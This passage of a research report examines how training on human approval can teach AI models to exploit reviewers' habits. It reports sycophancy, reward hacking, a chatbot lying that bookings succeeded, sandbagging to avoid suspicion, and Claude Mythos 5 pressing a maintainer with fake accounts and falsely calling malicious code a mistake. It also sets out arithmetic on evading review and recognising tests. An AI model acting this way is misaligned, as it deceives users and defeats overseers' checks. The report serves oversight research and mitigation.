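0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%.

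If training makes the model better at the task, so that 70% of its outputs are correct, approval rises to 75%. If the model gets no better but its wrong outputs become more convincing, so that reviewers approve 60% of them, approval also rises to 75%. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which happened. But out of every 100 outputs, the number that are wrong but approved falls from 20 to 12 in the first case and rises to 30 in the second.

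In the formula, raising c by one percentage point raises approval by a − f points, while raising f by one point raises it by 1 − c points. In the example, both gains are half a point. On a hard task where only 20% of outputs are correct, raising f by one point adds 0.8 points to approval, while raising c by one point still adds 0.5, so the model gains more approval by making wrong outputs look right than by getting more outputs right. On an easy task where 90% are correct, raising f by one point adds only 0.1. The effect of training also depends on which change is easier for the model to learn.

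As wrong outputs become more convincing, improving correctness raises approval by less. When f, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approve, rises from 40% to 60%, an extra percentage point of correctness adds 0.3 points of approval instead of 0.5.

Training can raise f only if reviewers' misses follow a pattern. The team in the first section's example, for instance, missed far more faults in long items than in short ones. If the misses are random, the model can gain approval only by getting more answers right or by presenting right answers more clearly, which raises a.

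### How training enlarges a small leaning

A leaning that many raters share survives averaging, and training can then make it much larger.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that raters under strain, for instance from reading distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. In their example, 20% of the choices come from raters in this state, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. This shifts the average by 3 points, so two answers that would have split raters 50–50 now split them 53–47. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce the shift.

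A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the comforting answer higher by

log(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12.

Developers then train the main model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

exp(0.12 / λ).

With an illustrative value of λ = 0.1, the odds of the comforting answer rise by a factor of 3.3. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would now give the comforting one 77% of the time, although raters preferred it only 53% of the time. A stronger penalty reduces this effect, but it also limits what the model can learn from good feedback.

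Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis, and the size of the effect in real training is unknown. They write about distress rather than tiredness or haste, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, including one caused by skipping the same difficult check.

### A model trained on two simple tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to this question. It measured how well people could judge a model's work before and after the model's training. In a pilot study for the programming part of the experiment, evaluators often relied on a few simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs.

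They built this habit into training by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and problems had 34 tests on average. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness had a lower correlation with people's verdicts, at 0.49.

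Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after training, without knowing which version wrote each one. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests.

The other part of the experiment used questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

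| | Programs | Questions, rewards from similar arguments | Questions, rewards from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 14.3 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 31.3% | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 45.7% | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 29.6% | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 47.9% | 65.1% | 70.2% |

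Correctness, c in the formula, barely improved in any of the three cases, while f rose by 18 to 24 points. For programs, the evaluators' catch rate fell from about 70% to 52%. With one of the reward models for questions, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the decline. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the questions, they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model.

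After training, the model's wrong programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. The programs often passed these tests, even though the model had never seen them. In the other task, evaluators found the trained model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing.

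When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than further training alone, caused most of the effect.

The programming result is direct evidence that training on a reward that reflects a reviewing habit can change the model's faults. But the researchers identified the habit and wrote it into the reward by hand, so the experiment doesn't test whether a reward model trained on ordinary approvals would have learned it. The sample was also small, with only ten programming evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after the model's training, but the increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

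The researchers also tried a probe, which looks for signs of a problem in a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on the trained model, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and disagreed. The training software had cut the passages so short that the model didn't have enough information to work out the answers to roughly 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model scored arguments about the passages without receiving any of the text.

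The formula predicts that, under these conditions, a model that can't find the right answer can't raise c, so it can earn more approval only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the rewards from Chatbot Arena, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

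When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions must therefore have made some difference, in addition to the missing text, but they did not test which.

The original researchers replied that the limits on what the reward model could see were part of the design, because they wanted to imitate the flawed supervision of people who don't have time to check a long article. They said popular training software commonly cuts texts short. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so.

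The critics have the stronger argument that this was not standard training. The human evaluators had the passage, though for only three minutes, so the reward model was a worse judge than the people it was supposed to represent. A developer who noticed that a model had no access to most of its reading material would normally fix the problem. But the reply is right that in some real tasks, neither the model nor its judge can establish the truth. The question-answering result is still informative about those tasks.

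In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the two question-answering setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Their corrected model was right more often, but 28% of its answers were still wrong, and they did not measure whether people had become more likely to believe the wrong answers.

The critics also questioned the programming experiment, though they didn't retrain that model. The software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is harder to read. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the result. The run that trained a model on true correctness supports this view. It probably used the same cut-offs, and if so, the cut-offs alone didn't make wrong programs so much more convincing.

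The programming result is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but it still holds. All these models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. A more capable model can do more tasks properly, so it has less to gain from only looking right, but it may also be better at making its failures look correct.

### Flattery and length in preference data

Some of raters' biases can enter a reward without anyone writing them in. One is a preference for sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Checking whether an answer is true takes much more effort than noticing that it agrees with you.

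In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain when training makes sycophancy worse. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistaken belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than the corrections.

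They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased where the reward model had favoured agreement and decreased where it had favoured correction. This matches their mathematical result that optimisation increases a behaviour when that behaviour is over-represented among the model's high-scoring answers. Whether training on approval produces flattery therefore depends on which answers the raters and the reward model favour.

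The effect also depends on how uncertain the original model is. If the model almost always corrects a particular mistake, it produces few sycophantic answers for training to favour.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement because a supportive answer may feel kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that sharing the mistake matters most when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will prefer the answer that confirms it. Users who rate their own conversations are in this position.

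Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that long answers are over-represented among preferred answers in training data, and that models trained on such data learn to write longer answers. A long answer is often better because it contains more useful information, but it also takes longer to check, and a rater who skims may credit it for thoroughness and miss its errors.

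Replacing overall preferences with a rubric doesn't necessarily help. In one set of rubrics that the paper describes, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers to the same question met more of these criteria, but length had no such connection with criteria about what an answer should leave out. This is a version of the checklist problem, since an answer can meet more criteria by including more.

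The newest evidence on whether reward models prefer long answers is mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be short or long. An older model gave long answers higher scores, but some of the best recent ones had overcorrected and gave them lower scores. Developers may therefore be wrong to assume that their own reward model always scores longer answers higher.

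*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods that weakened reward models' preference for longer answers also made the models worse at predicting people's choices overall. On questions where people did want the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper mainly argues that reward models rely on several surface features at once, so correcting one can shift the pressure of training onto another.

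Models can also become sycophantic without being trained on approval. The same paper cites research in which developers trained five models to imitate warm conversations, without using anyone's preferences. The models became about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. Sycophancy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's raters rewarded it.

### When users supply the feedback

Companies can also train on ratings from users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot. These ratings are free and plentiful, but users can be easier to exploit than paid raters because they reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training can favour only what works on raters in general.

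In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a chatbot on ratings from users played by language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. The users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

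In a setting that resembled therapy, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. All three conditions for an exploitable regularity held, because feedback depended on the kind of user, the conversation revealed which kind each user was, and the chatbot could change its answers to suit.

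Behaviour this selective is hard to find by sampling. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with the vulnerable 2% of users. With so few vulnerable users in training, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The obvious safeguards worked only partly. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the process, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, even though the model did better on the standard tests. When they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about success but learned to discourage users from booking instead.

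The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers decided in advance which users would reward bad advice. Their first descriptions of these users made the gullibility fairly plain, although the researchers report similar results without such explicit hints. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find a small group of users whose feedback is exploitable, if such a group exists and the model can recognise it. It doesn't measure how many real users are like this.

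A real case followed a few months later, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, concluded by 27 April that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

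Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, though none specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released the model because of these results and later said this was the wrong decision.

User approval was part of both the training and the final check. Asking users whether they approve of a model is a poor way to discover that it has learned to win their approval. The testers' doubts were more useful because the testers were judging the model by a different standard.

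This case is good evidence that the problem can reach a product with a very large number of users, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account, which it called an early assessment, does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Enjoying flattery also differs from skipping a check, though in both cases approval is not a reliable sign of quality.

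### Could tired approvals become training data?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and propose a loop in which developers train an agent on approvals from tired reviewers, and the training also makes the reviewers worse. The evidence that reviewers get worse is fairly strong, since Anthropic's testers and the students in the app-store experiment both caught a smaller share of dangers as they saw more prompts or warnings.

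It is much less certain whether tired reviewers' approvals are used in training. Mitchell and colleagues make this part of their argument conditional on developers treating approvals as evidence of success. They cite companies that evaluate agents by completion rates and by how often users disapprove, but a company could do that without training on the same data. The GPT-4o case shows that at least one company has trained on users' ratings, but a thumbs-up is an opinion about an answer, whereas people often approve a command just so the work can continue.

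If developers did train on approvals from tired reviewers, the first effect would be a weaker reward for correctness. Suppose fresh reviewers approve 95% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones. Raising the share of correct actions by one percentage point then raises the approval rate by 0.75 points. If tired reviewers approve 97% of correct actions and 70% of wrong ones, the same improvement raises it by only 0.27 points. Reviewers who approve everything reward neither correctness nor deception, because they approve correct work, convincing errors and obvious errors equally often. The loop therefore needs reviewers who are still somewhat attentive, and whose attention depends on how the output looks.

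Agents might also learn when reviewers are tired. An agent can usually see from the session history how many requests it has already made, which hints at how tired the reviewer is likely to be. Training could in principle teach it to associate a high number of requests with a higher chance of approval, much as the simulated chatbot learned to recognise certain users. None of the experiments described here tested this.

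There is some evidence that training a model on approval makes later reviews less accurate. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators made more mistakes about a model's programs after it had been trained this way. The evaluators worked just as hard as before, so the programs had become harder to judge without making anyone less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues expect a different effect, in which confident summaries and simple plans encourage people to skim. They cite research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic models more than less sycophantic ones, which suggests that reviewers might not object if an agent's style changed this way. But this research does not show that an agent's style makes its reviewers less attentive.

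None of these studies ran the whole loop with people. Williams and colleagues retrained their chatbot over several rounds of new feedback, but their simulated users had fixed weaknesses and never got tired. A proper test would need human reviewers whose approvals train the next version of the agent, and a separate measure of how many faults they catch in each round.

Other feedback could also interrupt the loop. Faulty software eventually fails, and customers complain. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its update within days of releasing it. The loop is more plausible for faults that stay hidden, because a mistaken approval may enter the training data long before anyone discovers the fault.

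Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for the loop by checking whether an agent's outputs become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show more signs of fatigue. This pattern would be a useful warning, but it could also appear simply because long tasks tire people and tend to end with summaries, which are easy to skim.

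## Whether models can use reviewers' habits on purpose

Training a model on reviewers' approval can shift its faults to areas that reviewers check poorly, even if the model has no concept of a reviewer. To use reviewers' habits on purpose, a model would also need to know how reviewers tend to behave, detect which kind of review it faces, have a reason to act on what it knows, and be consistent enough that nobody notices over many attempts. The evidence that models meet these conditions is strongest for knowledge and weakest for consistency.

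### What models know about reviewers

Much of the research on alert fatigue, automation bias and code review is public, so language models' training data probably includes a good deal of it. But a model trained on descriptions of a judge's weaknesses may not be able to exploit them.

Anthropic showed in 2025 that a model can learn to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it is doing so. Its researchers deliberately trained a model to do this, and four teams then investigated it to test how well auditing methods worked. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and made it available for anyone to download.

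The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring answers higher if they end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases but left out five. The model also exploited those five, which it had encountered only in the documents. Finally, they trained it not to admit what it was doing, after which it almost never confessed under automated questioning. One feature of its internal activity was still active when it exploited a bias, but the researchers weren't sure whether finding this feature would have led auditors to the hidden objective.

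The five held-back biases matter most because they show that a suitably trained model can exploit a weakness it has learned about only from a description. However, the researchers supplied the descriptions, the motive and the concealment, so both studies show that such a model is possible, not that one would arise naturally. The biases also belonged to reward models, and a tired person's habits are harder to describe in a document.

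### Whether a model has a reason to act

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly, and the grader is often automated. A model might respond by getting better at the task, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards and supplying that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents that made opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership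 wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second test of honesty.

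The researchers also tried harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions of the model again sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, the model's choices changed much less over the run, so it hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

These versions of o3 were never meant for users, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The trend may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, because the two models were trained differently, but then reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more focused on its grader.

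Training variety may be one factor in whether models seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, and seeking reward is one of these. *Physics of RL* had proposed a similar hypothesis using a simpler model.

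Training on many kinds of task favours working out what the grader wants over learning tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose that training consists of 10,000 rounds. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 10,000 times. If they are split equally among 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn a reward only 100 times, but working out what the grader wants can still earn one in every round. Variety also favours real competence that carries over from one task to another.

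A model that cares about an automated grader won't necessarily exploit a human reviewer. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, but their experiments didn't include human reviewers with habits. A model might care in the same way about the person who approves its commands, or it might treat that person as irrelevant because they don't set its reward.

However, an agent may not need such an unusual motive. If it is determined to finish a task and a reviewer can stop it, it already has a reason to care what the reviewer will accept.

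### Signs of which review it faces

Most measurements of whether models recognise oversight are about whether they recognise tests. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the system card (a report published with a new model) that Anthropic released for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. In one set of tests, the model's written output contained many clear signs that it recognised all three basic scenarios as tests. Anthropic left out the full results because it did not trust them to represent how the model would behave in a real situation.

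Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to a news article from Upstox, an Indian online broker, Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally behaved better when it suspected a test. Anthropic didn't think this was hiding important problems, but its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

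A model may also recognise oversight without writing anything about it. Højmark and colleagues cite a measurement that found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between training environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When researchers altered the part that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Fable 5 therefore had information about where a cheat might work and who was scoring it, which is closer to what deliberate exploitation would require.

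To judge whether a model can tell tests from real use, we need to know how often it suspects a test in real sessions as well as during tests. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of tests and 60% of real sessions. If half of all sessions are tests, its suspicion is right 57% of the time. If only 1 session in 100 is a test, its suspicion is right about 1% of the time. Test reports would make this model look highly aware, even though it would be nearly useless at telling when it could misbehave safely.

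Judging whether a reviewer is careful or tired is also a different skill from spotting a test. The session history offers some clues, but none of these measurements shows whether released models judge a reviewer's attention accurately.

### Working around an obstacle or managing a reviewer

An agent that works around an obstacle may not be thinking about a reviewer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour in Claude. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or access token, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. None of these actions requires a model to predict what a person would notice. Anthropic said the cases found so far had minimal impact.

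In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates incidents separately for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and for deceptiveness. An agent that openly ignores a limit can score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness. To exploit a reviewer's habits, an agent would have to choose its actions based partly on what the reviewer is likely to miss.

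Some models have reasoned roughly this way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its reasoning considered what would attract a checker's attention, but not the habits of any particular checker. Anthropic's case studies of misaligned behaviour also describe agents hiding a code change and coaching a human who was acting for them.

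The case closest to real human review came in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The test allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI (2026) reported that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it.

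According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), another developer examined the model's code and warned that it was malicious. The model claimed it was an honest mistake, appeared to fix it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs, including this one. In five of the other eight, according to XenoSpectrum, the model expected an AI system to review its code and tried to influence that reviewer.

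Mythos 5 evidently knew that its code would be reviewed and tried to influence the verdict, which goes well beyond working around an obstacle. But it was answering objections that any alert reviewer might raise, and there is no sign that it was responding to the maintainer's tiredness or habits. It was also being tested without its normal safeguards. So neither this incident nor the others described here involve a deployed model adapting to a particular reviewer's fatigue.

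The model also seems to have misread its situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An auditor who reads a model's reasoning may therefore find an excuse for the action and learn little about what produced it.

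### Going unnoticed over many attempts

Even a weak reviewer will probably catch a model that keeps trying. If the reviewer catches each attempt with probability c, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n get through is

(1 − c)ⁿ.

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a model has a 48% chance of getting five such commands past review and a 5% chance of getting 20 past.

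This is reassuring only if someone notices the refusals and connects them. Suppose a model makes one dangerous attempt in every 100,000 sessions and runs in 100 million sessions, each with a different user. It makes 1,000 attempts, and at the same catch rate users refuse 136 of them. Each of those users sees one odd command and moves on. If each session also contains one ordinary prompt and users refuse 3% of those, the 136 refusals are scattered among about 3 million others.

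Tests before release pose a similar problem for the model. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will still mistake 10 out of every 1,000 for real use. A model that misbehaved whenever it took a situation for real use would therefore misbehave in about 10 of those tests. One that misbehaved on only 1 in 1,000 of those occasions would probably not misbehave in any of the tests, but it would also achieve much less after release.

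The known cases don't suggest that models are very good at hiding what they are doing. Mythos 5 carried on after a developer had exposed its code, and the late version of o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was following the grader. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 2 of every million completions and no long-running strategic deception, though these results leave out any deception that the monitoring failed to recognise.

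Consistency also matters less if one success is enough. A deployed model may face no penalty for a refused attempt, as the discussion of deterrence showed, and a single approved command can destroy a database.

### Two readings of the record

Sceptics can explain most of this record by ordinary error and overeagerness. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the summer's incidents on weak operational security and on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault in the models involves a hidden plan against reviewers. Some instructions in the AISI test also mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions, and that in the most serious case it had tried permitted methods first.

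People who are more worried reply that successful exploitation would leave little trace, because reviewers don't report faults they miss. The known cases are therefore mostly ones that somebody caught. This is a fair point about the evidence, but it doesn't show that hidden cases exist.

A search that finds nothing should reassure us more if it was likely to detect the behaviour. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is exploiting its reviewers. If a search would detect this 95% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it would detect this 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%.

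*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the largest transcript search so far, but the search did not look specifically for models exploiting reviewers' habits. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing as severe as four incidents it already knew about. It selected transcripts for closer review by signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that took advantage of an inattentive reviewer without going online. An earlier and much smaller scan had missed one of the four incidents.

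METR's review of Anthropic's risk report also gives limited comfort. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of alignment training or safeguards. They considered the report far too weak to confidently rule out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their own review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

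The two readings differ most clearly on newer models, which did much less of this than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI compared them. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. If that is why they were cautious, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

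The sceptics are probably right that the motive in most of the known cases was overeagerness to finish. But an overeager agent may also work out what its reviewer will let through and exploit that deliberately, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

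## Making human review less tiring and less predictable

An organisation can close a predictable gap in review without first proving that a model is exploiting it. A model can exploit the gap only if the catch rate varies with some feature, the model can detect that feature, and it can change it, so removing any one of these conditions is enough to prevent exploitation. Ranking requests better, seeding errors, forcing reviewers to think and adding second reviewers mainly address the first condition by raising the catch rate where it is low, which also catches more honest mistakes. Random audits and rotation make the gap harder to detect, and limiting the model's choices makes it harder to exploit, but neither approach does much about accidental faults.

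### Fewer and better-ranked requests

In a tiered alert system, the software grades each warning by severity and interrupts the doctor only for serious ones. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, tested this in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. The 9,887 patients in the study received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations under the new system, compared with 35.6 without it. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers estimated the reduction at 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

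The trial is unusually good evidence because it was randomised and counted the drugs patients received rather than the buttons doctors clicked. But only five of the nine units had shown interaction alerts before. The trial presumably introduced them in the other four, so the 12% doesn't isolate the benefit of showing doctors fewer useless alerts.

A 2014 change at a Baltimore hospital is a more direct test of cutting alerts, though it was not randomised. The hospital stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that doctors and other staff cancelled in response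 rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%. This could have happened without anyone paying more attention. Suppose that a quarter of the original alerts were severe, and that staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. The average before the change would have been

0.25 × 3.9% + 0.75 × 1.5% = 2.1%.

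Removing the intermediate alerts would then raise the average to 3.9% even if staff treated every severe alert exactly as before.

Staff responses to the kinds of alert that the hospital did not change are a better test of attention. Staff accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug warnings both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The change therefore spared staff many interruptions, but there is no sign that it made them more attentive to the remaining alerts.

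Severity is also a poor guide to whether an alert is useful for a particular patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at another teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts graded "very severe". Almost half of these alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. Some false alarms occurred because the software didn't account for facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. Approval prompts also need context, because deleting a folder may be harmless in a disposable copy but disastrous in the original.

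Making alerts less intrusive may help only for a while. A hospital in Seoul replaced pop-ups with messages beside the prescription, and doctors overrode a fairly low 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts. But Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) found in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* that the override rate began to rise after about a year. The average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months of the study than in the first twelve. The number of alerts also rose, so the doctors may have been reacting to the extra load as well as getting used to the messages.

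### Reviewing larger pieces of work

Reviewers can also receive fewer requests if each one covers more work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which an agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. If an agent renames a function in 30 files, the reviewer reads one set of changes instead of answering 30 prompts. Any file the agent changed in some other way should stand out, and the reviewer can start with the riskiest files.

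A batch can become too large to read. It also arrives after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has deleted a database. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also propose deciding in advance what an agent may do without approval. A sensible division would let the agent batch any action the reviewer can undo and require separate approval for each one they can't.

In plan review, a person checks the agent's plan before the work starts. But the plan is also AI output, and people may accept it uncritically if it looks coherent, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Reviewing the plan makes the agent less likely to set out to do the wrong thing, but somebody still has to check that it followed the plan.

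### Seeded errors

Many airports routinely seed errors. Their software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they found it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures how many threats each screener finds. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

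Signal detection theory predicts that seeds will make reviewers readier to report a threat. Suppose 1 of every 1,000 prompts is dangerous, and a team adds 20 dangerous-looking seeds. Reviewers now see 21 prompts they should refuse for every 999 harmless ones. If a reviewer treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, a refusal without seeds is justified only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to come from a dangerous prompt as from a harmless one. With seeds, that threshold falls to about 48 times. The reviewer should catch more real dangers, but will also refuse more harmless commands.

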